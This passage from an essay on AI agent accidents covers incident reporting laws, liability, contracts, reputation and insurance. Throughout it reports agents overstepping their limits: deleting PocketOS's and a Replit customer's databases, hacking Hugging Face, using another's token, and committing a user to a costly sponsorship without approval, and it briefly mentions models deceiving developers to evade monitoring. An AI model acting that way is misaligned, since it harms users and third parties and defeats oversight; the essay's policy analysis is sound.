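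These reports are good evidence that a hazard exists, but not of how common it is. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* carries a notice that NASA does not verify them. Monthly intake has grown about 25-fold from roughly 400 in the early days, but nobody concludes that flying has become 25 times more dangerous. Annual intake also fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced air traffic. NASA separately surveyed pilots, but the National Academies found flaws serious enough to advise against using the survey's public data for rates or trends. Aviation therefore learned a great deal from small failures without knowing how many there were. The agent industry could do the same, and its lack of a denominator for calculating failure rates does not justify waiting.

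The bargain itself is harder to copy. A pilot was there, understands what nearly happened, and has a license to protect. Someone whose agent deleted a folder may understand little of what happened and lacks that incentive to report it. Companies mostly fear lawsuits and embarrassment, which a regulator's waiver doesn't prevent. However, software can log agents' near misses without waiting for anyone to report them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the US standards agency NIST run a voluntary, anonymized database on NASA's model, alongside mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a pool of insurers' claims data.

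### What the law makes companies report

Some disclosure is already mandatory, but legislators wrote the rules for much larger disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these include theft of, tampering with, or loss of control of a model if it results in death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" that comes to pass. The forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarizes a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crime by the AI itself, or loss of control.

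A deleted company database falls far short of this. Even a deletion costing a billion dollars would count only if regulators accepted that an agent carelessly pursuing its assigned task had escaped control. Most near misses don't count either, because the California Legislature narrowed several categories during drafting to events that actually cause harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which is a different problem from recklessness.

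Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the section of the code reproduced by Counsel Stack, the report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. That would be of little use to an investigator following Ezell and colleagues. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and other companies will see only an anonymized annual summary.

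New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Legislators revised it to resemble California's law, so a deleted database probably won't count as a reportable incident in New York either.

The European Union has a lower threshold for reporting. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents", which include death, serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property. A large enough deletion might qualify if lost data counts as property. The PocketOS deletion probably would not, because the company got its data back. The EU also wants more detailed reports. A 2025 draft of the code of practice for these developers called for the chain of events and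 an analysis of root causes.

Europe's older privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may require more of these accidents to be reported. It treats accidental loss of personal data as a breach, and the company responsible for the data must generally tell a regulator within 72 hours unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A European company in PocketOS's position might well have had to report its missing customer records. But the company using the agent would send that report to a privacy regulator, which has no particular reason to ask which model sent the command or to tell the model's developer.

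### Outsiders with a desk inside

Since autumn 2026, a few outsiders have been able to look at developers' records directly. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

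OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test or inspect AI systems. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Delaying an accident report matters more than delaying most research, because other companies may be running the same agent with the same permissions in the meantime.

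These evaluators could check whether a developer that sees a pattern of failures does anything about it, which no incident database can show. They are less likely to discover the failures. If the programmer with the missing folder never complained, or used a model running entirely on the laptop, the developer has nothing to show them.

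## Who pays under the law when an agent causes damage

A developer that knows about a flaw still has to decide whether to fix it. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm caused to others, can change that decision. If a company has to pay for all the harm its product does, it saves money by taking every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Suppose a coding agent has a flaw with a 0.1% chance of costing each of 1,000 customers $200,000. On average one customer will lose that amount, so the expected loss is $200,000. The seller can fix the flaw for $50,000. A seller that must pay for the full loss will fix it, which saves the seller and its customers a combined $150,000 on average. But if the contract caps damages at $240 per customer, the price of a year's subscription at $20 a month, the seller expects to pay only $240 and would need some other reason to spend $50,000 on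 the fix.

Even without a cap, the seller pays only when victims notice the loss, make a claim and win. In this example, the fix is worth making for the seller only if victims recover more than a quarter of their losses. That share is high for accidents that people often overlook or keep to themselves.

Economists' standard reply is that prices can give sellers the same incentive as the law to make agents safer, but customers can't see a 0.1% flaw, and third parties have no say in the price. Customers who understood the risk would pay $50 more for the safer agent, because each faces an expected loss of $200 and the fix costs $50 per customer.

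Customers may also be able to prevent the damage more cheaply than the seller can. If a separate backup costs $30 and prevents the whole loss, it's better for 1,000 customers to keep backups than for the seller to fix the flaw. But customers who knew that the seller would pay for everything might not keep backups. So making the seller pay in full isn't always the best rule, even if the only goal is to prevent accidents.

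The law can make companies pay in two main ways. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this. A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The seller in the example fails that test because the $50,000 fix costs less than the $200,000 of harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm however careful it was. If the fix cost $300,000, neither rule would lead the seller to make it, but under strict liability the seller would still owe the $200,000, so it might sell fewer agents or let them do less. That matters because much of the danger comes from how much work companies give agents, as well as from how well they build them.

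### What the contracts leave

For a customer, the contract is usually the first thing that determines who pays. Anthropic's terms for businesses cap its liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of service. ConductAtlas also quotes a clause from Cohere, a Canadian developer, that sets the same cap. For Anthropic's consumer products, it quotes a limit of six months of payments or $100, whichever is greater, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. In the example, each customer would have to spend almost $4,200 a month before the seller's liability under a 12-month cap gave it a reason to make the $50,000 fix.

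The exclusions may matter more than the caps, because Anthropic's business terms also rule out claims for lost data, lost revenue and lost profits, which make up most of what a firm loses when an agent deletes its database. The firm might not recover even its year of fees. The cap does not apply to Anthropic's promises to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against its customers, and since 2024 those promises have included copyright claims over what the model writes. Developers will evidently accept a large liability when enough business customers demand it, but they have not made a similar standard promise about deleted data.

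Anysphere added a warning to Cursor's terms in June 2025 that users bear all risks of using the AI's suggestions, as Schneider (2025) reported in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* for businesses disclaimed all liability for test versions of new features. In August 2026 the company stopped sending disputes to private arbitration and required customers to sue in two Texas counties instead, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026). Court filings are normally public, so this change could help other people learn from disputes, but few people will hire a Texas lawyer over a few thousand dollars.

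Costs can also fail to reach the company in the supply chain that can retrain the model. In the PocketOS case, only Anthropic, which supplied the model, can do that. If Anysphere had paid PocketOS for the deletion and then tried to recover the money from Anthropic, Anthropic's standard terms would have let it recover very little, though a customer of Anysphere's size may have negotiated better terms.

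Many courts won't enforce a liability cap if the customer proves that the seller committed fraud or was grossly negligent. A seller can also lose the cap's protection by handling its case badly, as Air Canada did in a well-known dispute over its AI.

### An airline's chatbot and an C$812 bill

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket at full price and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew, applied within a week and spent months asking for the money. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem, but Air Canada still didn't pay.

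British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so that defense failed too.

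Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Moffatt waited 15 months for the award. A rational airline would not spend much on a better chatbot to avoid bills of that size, unless many more customers sued or the publicity hurt it. The case matters mainly because the tribunal rejected the airline's excuse, but the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

The Moffatt case also concerned a chatbot that gave bad information, not an agent that took an action. That difference matters legally when the loss is purely financial, as Moffatt's was. Courts in many places are reluctant to award damages for such losses in tort (the law of wrongs outside contract), but careless statements to a customer who relies on them are one of the exceptions.

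### Losses that nobody has to repay

California law generally holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured brought the harm on themselves, according to a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. But the state's courts limit recovery for purely financial losses. When a gas storage field near Los Angeles leaked for months from October 2015, thousands of residents left and local shops lost their customers. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that businesses that had suffered no injuries or property damage could not recover the lost income, even if the gas company had been careless.

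Courts do this because one accident can spread financial losses through an economy almost without limit, and a careless party could owe far more than its carelessness deserves. But the rule also lets sellers leave real harm out of their calculations. The car rental firms that lost their bookings in the PocketOS deletion were in a similar position to those shops. They might argue that the data was their property, but courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

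Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has limited the defenses available to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* fairly describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". AB 316 creates no new right to sue, and a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more to blame.

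That last argument can undo much of the incentive. Suppose the seller in the example has no cap, but a jury puts 80% of the fault on a customer who left a password with broad access in a project file. If juries did the same in every such case, the seller would expect to pay $40,000, which is less than the fix costs.

How courts will treat foreseeability is harder to predict. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that neither the developer nor the user can know which sequence of steps an agent will take. Some scholars reply that the general kind of failure is foreseeable even if the particular one is not. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty to take care, but argues that it doesn't settle how a court should divide the blame. But juries may treat unexpected behavior by an AI as foreseeable, and as evidence that the company's safeguards were inadequate, according to Monroy in *How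 Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*.

If Monroy is right, small failures could be useful even when the first victim recovers nothing, because each publicized accident makes it harder for the next company to say that it could not have known about the risk. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 recorded the model using a token that belonged to someone else, and a lawyer could show that page to a jury. But this also gives companies another reason not to record such mistakes.

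### Europe covers people but not business data

The European Union has gone much further to protect consumers. Its revised product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), apply to products that companies first sell or put into use after December 8, 2026. They define software as a product and impose liability without proof of carelessness, though the victim must prove a defect, damage and the link between them. A recital reproduced by Lexaris clarifies that the definition includes software that runs on a remote server, and that a company providing an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

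Several provisions would help someone harmed by an agent:

- A contract cannot cap or exclude what the company owes the injured person.
- The maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the product, so a victim could pursue the model's developer as well as the deployer.
- If a company doesn't hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the company proves otherwise. The same presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.
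- Warnings do not make a defective product safe. In the recitals published by the Council of the European Union, legislators also specify that a manufacturer who designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm it does.

A company whose database an agent has deleted cannot claim under these rules, because only natural persons can. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data "not used for professional purposes". The rule for data is stricter than the rule for other property, which excludes only things that people use exclusively for work. A laptop used for both work and family therefore qualifies, but a folder holding both family photos and client files probably does not. Purely financial losses, such as a purchase that an agent made without permission, do not qualify either.

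The directive therefore makes developers liable for severe accidents but not for the minor failures that might come before them. If an agent gives a patient the wrong dose, its maker may owe damages with no contractual limit. If the same agent wipes the clinic's appointment system, the maker owes the clinic nothing under the directive. The directive can still help prevent minor failures. A developer that fears paying for injuries, and has enough assets to do so, has reason to stop its agents from guessing, and agents that guess less will also delete fewer databases. But the developer would be acting on its forecast of a disaster rather than on losses it had already suffered.

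Manufacturers also have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. As in California, earlier failures should weaken that defense, because they add to what companies can be expected to know.

The new rules will take effect unevenly. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having written them into national law, while twelve other countries had drafts. Products already on sale stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Agents get new models so often that many will probably not stay under the old rules for long.

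In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which might have helped businesses because it would have covered firms as well as individuals. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's carelessness had caused what its AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so a European firm whose data an agent deletes must rely on its contract and on national law.

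### The FTC and "rogue" agents

A regulator can act when no single victim has a claim worth bringing. In the United States, that regulator is mainly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Until recently, the FTC was moving away from this kind of case. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in August that the FTC had cut back enforcement over what AI products can do, but still pursued companies that deceived customers about those products.

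OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, because OpenAI had not isolated them properly. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, describes how Washington's tone suddenly changed afterward. By early October, news reports had confirmed that the FTC was formally investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. On October 15, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

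This is some of the better evidence that a failure well short of a catastrophe can change what the authorities do. However, it wasn't a typical minor failure, because the agents had broken into the systems of a well-known company. A subpoena seems very unlikely when one programmer has lost a folder.

At a Reuters event on September 25, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He said that where companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the logs later showed it doing what it had been told. He wants to rely on existing law, and suggested that the FTC's power over companies that hide data breaches might extend to AI developers. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) rightly cautions that none of this is law yet.

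Ferguson is right that "rogue" is a convenient word for a company to use about its own product. But his comparison doesn't fit reckless agents well, because nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete anything. Brinsa points out that the agent broke its written rules while staying within the access it had. The comparison also doesn't settle who should pay. If the person who instructs a tool is responsible for what it does, that person could easily be the user.

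His record suggests that he would look for deception first. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews, arguing that a company isn't liable merely because others could misuse its product. The same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading consumers about what its AI could do. The FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025. Under his approach, a deployer that advertises guardrails that don't work faces more legal risk than one that promises nothing, even if their agents are equally unsafe. Companies could respond by making agents safer, or just by making fewer promises.

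Hacking laws fit accidents even less well. The main federal one applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in the autumn that this makes hacking laws poorly suited to agents, so the owner of a website that an agent broke into by mistake may have trouble using them.

### Developer, deployer or user

In early 2026 an entrepreneur, Sebastian Heyneman, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organizers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend. Yao, who retells the story from the *New York Times*, describes no lawsuit. Yao gives four examples of AI systems causing harm. Two come from litigation and concern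 a lawyer's brief with invented cases and companion chatbots accused of encouraging self-harm. The other two involve agents that acted without approval, and they come from press reports and a victim's own account.

If Heyneman had used a human assistant, the law would have been clear about who pays. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of someone with authority to spend $100 who spends $150. That person owes the extra $50. A software agent has no money and can't be deterred by a penalty, so the $50 has to come from its user, the company that sold it, or the other party to the deal.

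Yao would assign liability according to how the harmful step came about. If the user controlled every step, the AI was a tool, and ordinary product law applies. If the user set the goal and the agent chose the means, courts can borrow from the law on independent contractors, under which liability depends on who controlled the work. Yao calls it drift if the agent changed its aims or took an unapproved step without checking. Employers often aren't liable for harm an employee causes while pursuing personal business, and Yao would treat the user similarly and apply strict product liability to the agent. The PocketOS deletion looks like drift, which would move the loss from PocketOS toward the companies that supplied the agent.

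The proposal depends on complete logs, which victims often lack. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also want courts to examine how the AI operated, including its apparent goals, what it could predict and what safeguards it had. Courts would use this as evidence of fault by the developer, the company that adapted the model, the deployer or the user. That would discourage companies from leaving safeguards out, but each case would need an expert investigation, which few people would pay for over a $5,000 loss.

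The argument for making developers pay is that they can fix dangerous behavior in an agent once for every customer, see failures across many customers, and spread the cost through their prices. The argument for making deployers and users pay is that they know what the agent can reach. A developer that charges $20 a month doesn't know whether its agent is editing a hobby website or a hospital's records. If it had to pay for damage to either, it would have to charge the hobbyist for the hospital's risk or keep the agent away from both. Some users would also take less care of their own systems if the developer paid for the damage.

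Both arguments are right, but about different precautions. Only the developer can train the model not to guess, the deployer can require confirmation before any irreversible action, and only the customer can decide where to keep its backups. A sensible rule would leave each party with enough of the loss to make its own precaution worthwhile.

Standard contracts now leave nearly all of the loss with the customer, who already has a strong reason to keep backups. Shifting part of it to developers and deployers would therefore probably prevent more accidents than adding to the customer's share. Their liability could still be capped. Parcel carriers cap what they owe for a lost package but let the sender declare a higher value and pay for it. An agent seller could do the same, and customers could get some idea from the extra charge of how risky the seller thinks its agent is.

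## Whether customers and investors punish failures

A seller can lose customers over a failure even if its contract protects it from their claims. That threat makes agents safer only if enough customers hear about a failure, blame a company that could have prevented it, know of a safer product, and find it worth the trouble to switch.

In the earlier example, a seller with 1,000 customers at $20 a month could spend $50,000 to fix a flaw that will on average cost one of them $200,000. If customers typically stay for three years, and we ignore the cost of serving them, each is worth $720. The accident would therefore have to drive away about 70 customers, not just the victim, for the fix to pay for itself. If half of the customers hear about the accident, half of those blame the seller, half of those know of a safer agent, and half of those bother to switch, about 62 leave. The seller loses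 about $45,000, so it is slightly better off leaving the flaw alone. If it charged $100 a month, the same departures would cost it about $225,000, and it would make the fix. Reputation therefore protects buyers of expensive products better.

Several of these steps work poorly for agents. Few accidents become public. When the PocketOS deletion became public, the press mixed up the companies involved, and Crane mostly blamed Railway. A safer alternative may also be hard to find, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A customer who left Cursor could easily end up using the same Claude model in another coding tool. The new tool might still be safer if it blocked destructive commands, but the customer would need to know that it did.

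### When buyers cannot judge safety

The economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum reviewed economic models of product safety and found that the less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further the seller's care tends to fall below the level best for society (summarized in Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

A seller's track record can partly make up for what buyers can't see, though Yongmin Chen and Xinyu Hua found that this works less well as competition increases. The intuition is that a seller protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, and it expects smaller profits in a crowded market. But when products are close substitutes and buyers can compare their safety, sellers may compete by making them safer, and in some models they take more care than is worthwhile.

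Which of these effects is stronger for AI probably depends on the type of failure. Trout points out that AI companies have good commercial reasons to reduce frequent mistakes, such as made-up facts, because customers notice them and use the product less. Preventing a rare disaster brings no such advantage, at least not soon enough to help a startup that has to show investors fast growth. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents, and he argues for mandatory insurance against catastrophes, so he has an interest in finding that the market does too little to prevent them. But the reasoning is sound, because customers learn about an agent mainly from its common mistakes.

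Competitors may also share a reputation, because customers often know more about an industry than about any one company's product. Suppose a developer with a fifth of the market causes an accident that costs the industry $10 million in business, with losses divided by market share. That developer loses $2 million and its competitors lose $8 million. Each developer then has too little reason to be careful, and can benefit from the care that others take.

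About 60% of business leaders said they had intentionally slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions, according to a January 2026 World Economic Forum article that Trout and colleagues cite. This is some evidence for the optimists' claim that unreliable AI loses business. However, the question was about AI in general, not agents, and leaders who slow down all their AI projects punish careful developers along with careless ones.

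Despite the slowdown, companies' spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. It might have grown even faster without the fear of errors, but a developer whose sales quadruple will hardly feel that customers are punishing it. Many customers have also not used the extra time to prepare. In another survey that Trout and colleagues cite, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

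### Share prices after a data breach

Investors can punish a company even if its customers stay. There are too few known agent accidents at listed companies to study this properly, so the closest large body of evidence is about cyberattacks.

Most of the evidence comes from event studies. Researchers use a company's past share price to estimate how its shares would normally have moved on a given day, and compare that with how they moved when news of a cyberattack came out. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025) did this for 776 incidents at US companies between 2012 and 2022 in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*. Shares fell by an average of 0.15% more than expected on the day of the news, and by 0.30% over three days. The estimated fall over 11 days was larger, at 0.39%, but the difference from normal was no longer statistically significant over 11 or 21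 days. This doesn't show that the shares recovered, because ordinary price movements make small effects hard to detect over longer periods.

The reported first-day loss of $309 million per company is the average fall of 0.15% multiplied by the companies' average market value of $206 billion. It sounds much more serious than 0.15%, but a few enormous companies pull up the average market value. For a company worth $10 billion, a fall of 0.15% is $15 million.

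The differences between incidents are more informative than the average:

- **Publicity.** Shares fell by 0.41% over three days when national or other influential media covered the attack, and by a statistically insignificant 0.05% when only minor outlets did.
- **Repetition.** A company's first incident cost it 0.79% over three days. Later ones cost 0.14%, which was also insignificant.
- **Expectations.** Companies with better policies for protecting data lost about 1.5 percentage points more than others.

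Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali suggest that investors had already allowed for the risk of attacks at companies with earlier incidents or weak policies. This is reasonable for investors, but it creates poor incentives, because a company they already expect to fail has little to lose from another failure, unlike one with a good record.

It isn't clear whether investors are getting used to breaches in general. *Regulation of data breach publication* reports that McShane and Nguyen found reactions grew harsher from 2007 until 2013, then weakened and sometimes became positive. But Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found larger falls after June 2015, when the US government disclosed a huge theft of its personnel records. Their comparison is weak because they had only 81 incidents from before that date.

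Some estimates are much larger. *The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value* (Mishra, 2026) compares companies' shares with the broad US market after 176 breaches that each affected at least 10,000 people. A year later, the shares were on average 4.9% behind the market. This comparison is simpler than an event study, and many other things affect a company's share price over a year. The gap was 2.6% after 101 trading days, 1.6% after 151 and 2.8% after 201, and these changes probably had little to do with the breaches. The firm behind the analysis also sells scores that predict cyber risk.

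Of the 1,414 cyber incidents that the insurance broker Aon examined, only 56, or about 4%, seriously damaged the company's reputation by Aon's definition, so an executive might reasonably bet on avoiding such damage. Shareholders lost an average of 27% in those 56 incidents, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber events tied to shareholder losses*, but Aon chose them partly because the companies' share prices had fallen.

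*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments (2026)* cautions that this evidence reflects what investors expected a breach to cost, not its actual cost, and covers only listed companies that announced one. PocketOS, Replit and Anysphere were all private when their agent accidents happened.

Company accounts give a better measure of the real cost. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) compares 338 attacked companies with similar ones that had not been attacked, from a year before the attack to a year after. The attacked companies earned less and spent more. Those whose data was stolen borrowed and invested in repairs and better systems, while those hit by ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, lost business and earnings but made no comparable investment.

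An agent deleting a database is more like ransomware than theft, because the company loses the use of its data but no secrets get out. If the pattern carries over, these accidents will hurt companies without leading to much investment in prevention. One possible reason for the difference is that theft harms customers, who may sue or complain to a regulator, whereas a company can treat downtime as its own problem. Mutallimov and colleagues don't test this explanation.

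There is less evidence on customers. According to the same paper's review of earlier work, one study found that breaches often had no statistically significant effect on sales and market share, and another found a significant effect on revenue but none on net income.

A bigger problem with applying this evidence to agents is that breach studies mostly cover the attacked company, the equivalent of PocketOS. They provide little evidence on whether anyone punishes the maker of the faulty software, the equivalent of Anysphere or Anthropic.

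### CrowdStrike, Replit and Cursor

CrowdStrike is a better comparison because it supplied the software that failed. On July 19, 2024, the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of its customers' Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies alone lost $5.4 billion. The failure was widely known, and most people correctly blamed CrowdStrike.

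CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a third of their value in about two weeks, although part of that came from a fall in the whole market. By late November they were back above their price before the fall. Most customers stayed, and the company reported that it had kept 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, a drop of less than half a percentage point. To keep them, it offered free extra products and flexible terms, which it expected to cost about $60 million in revenue over two quarters.

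The $60 million cost to CrowdStrike is enough to justify a lot of testing, but it is only about 1% of what Parametrix estimated the customers had lost. Lawsuits and lost new business would raise the share. The retention figure also understates how many customers were unhappy, because many were still under contract, and replacing security software on thousands of machines is slow and risky. Switching is usually much easier for a programmer who uses a coding agent, so agent companies may have more to fear from a failure this visible.

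Replit and Anysphere have not visibly suffered from their agents' failures so far. Replit said in June 2025 that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million. In July, its agent deleted a customer's live database, and the story spread widely. In September, Replit reported an annual rate of $150 million and raised money at a valuation of $3 billion, almost three times its 2023 valuation. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, was already much larger when Cursor deleted PocketOS's data. It had reported an annual rate above $1 billion five months earlier, so even a few thousand cancellations at $20 a month would have cost it less than 0.1% of its revenue.

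Replit might have grown even more without the deletion, perhaps to $170 million. Most of its new customers may never have heard about the accident, and some who had may have kept Replit for hobby projects but not trusted it with a real business. These effects wouldn't be visible in total revenue. A better test would compare cancellations before and after the news, or Replit's growth with that of similar tools that had no publicized accident. Still, the figures show that any penalty was small compared with demand for the product, which gives an executive deciding between a safeguard and a new feature a strong reason to choose the feature.

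### Self-driving cars

The best evidence that the market rewards safety comes from self-driving cars. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo expanded cautiously and published a lot about its safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had a worse safety record. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and critics often accused Tesla of testing unfinished software on its customers. Waymo became the leader, Cruise closed and Uber sold its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains these outcomes.

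Accidents probably helped end the self-driving car programs at Uber and Cruise, but customers had little to do with it. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the state's governor suspended the company's testing there. Uber sold the unit in December 2020, while it was also shedding other unprofitable businesses. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. About three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting its safety. General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Investors therefore punished Cruise only after a regulator had barred it from its most important market. The people hurt in both accidents were pedestrians, so passengers could have remained happy with the rides.

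Narayanan and Kapoor describe the role of regulation as "small but helpful", which is hard to reconcile with their view that losing its license was a big part of why Cruise fell behind. Regulators may have written few rules, but every company knew they could stop it from driving on public roads.

Four companies are also too few to separate the effect of safety from other causes of success. Waymo started earlier than its rivals and belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, which could afford to wait years for a profit. Waymo may have succeeded because it was careful, or its wealth may have made both the care and the success possible. Its caution did not prevent it from raising $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion in February 2026.

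Tesla fits the pattern less well. In August 2025, a Florida jury found the company partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla had started its own robotaxi service in Texas two months earlier, and it ended 2025 worth well over $1 trillion. Its value depends on many things besides safety, but investors were willing to back a company with a reputation for taking risks.

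Unlike the car companies, a company selling a coding agent doesn't need a permit, so no official can suspend one to take the product off the market three weeks after a bad accident. If the threat of losing a permit was the main pressure on car companies, the success of the careful ones is little evidence of what customers alone will do.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss social media as an industry in which the market did not reward safety. Critics have blamed its recommendation algorithms for many social problems, and competition made this worse, as TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendations. They give two reasons why social media turned out differently from transportation. First, investigators can usually tell after a crash whether the vehicle was at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers immediately, whereas researchers still disagree about what harm social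 media does. Second, people have had more than a century to decide what to expect from a safe vehicle, and in the first decades of the car they did not consider safety the manufacturer's job.

Agents will probably cause some failures that are easy to trace and some that are not. If an agent deletes a database, everyone can see when it happened, and the customer can check a log to find out which program sent the command. But an agent might instead add small errors to a customer's code for a year until something breaks. By then, several people and perhaps several agents will have worked on the same code, and the customer may not know which agent to stop using.

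## What insurers do with agent losses

A customer who can't tell which agent damaged its code will learn little from the loss. An insurer that covers thousands of customers is more likely to learn, because it sees the same failure many times and pays for it each time. Some legal scholars think insurers can act as private regulators by turning scattered losses into safety rules. Others think insurance often just makes companies careless.

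### From a claim to a safety rule

Suppose an insurer covers the same 1,000 customers, who each have a 0.1% chance of losing $200,000 and could prevent the loss with a $30 backup. It charges each customer $240 and expects to pay out an average of $200 per customer. When an agent deletes a customer's data, the customer has to describe what happened in order to collect. This is an improvement, because an uninsured company can restore what it has and say nothing. After enough claims, the insurer may notice that nearly all of them come from customers without a separate backup.

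An insurer can take $100 off the premium for anyone who keeps a backup. The customer saves $70 after paying for the backup, and the insurer gives up $100 in premium to avoid $200 in expected claims. The insurer can also refuse to cover customers without backups, send someone to inspect the backups, or pay for research into safer storage.

Insurers have done all of these things in other industries. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became about 30% safer. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on their engineers' safety reports. Car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes ratings, which led manufacturers to redesign their cars.

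The fullest example comes from medicine. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and the anesthesiologists' professional society began pooling confidential records of settled claims. They looked for common causes, published better practices, and gave discounts of 15–25% to doctors who adopted them. According to Trout and colleagues, patient deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Medicine was improving in other ways, so the project doesn't explain the whole decline. Deaths and permanent brain damage also fell from 56% to 32% of claims, so the gains were not limited to minor injuries.

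Inspection is especially important for agents because customers often misunderstand their own systems. Before the deletion, PocketOS could honestly have told an insurer that it had recent backups. An inspector who asked where the backups were stored would have learned that deleting the volume would delete them too.

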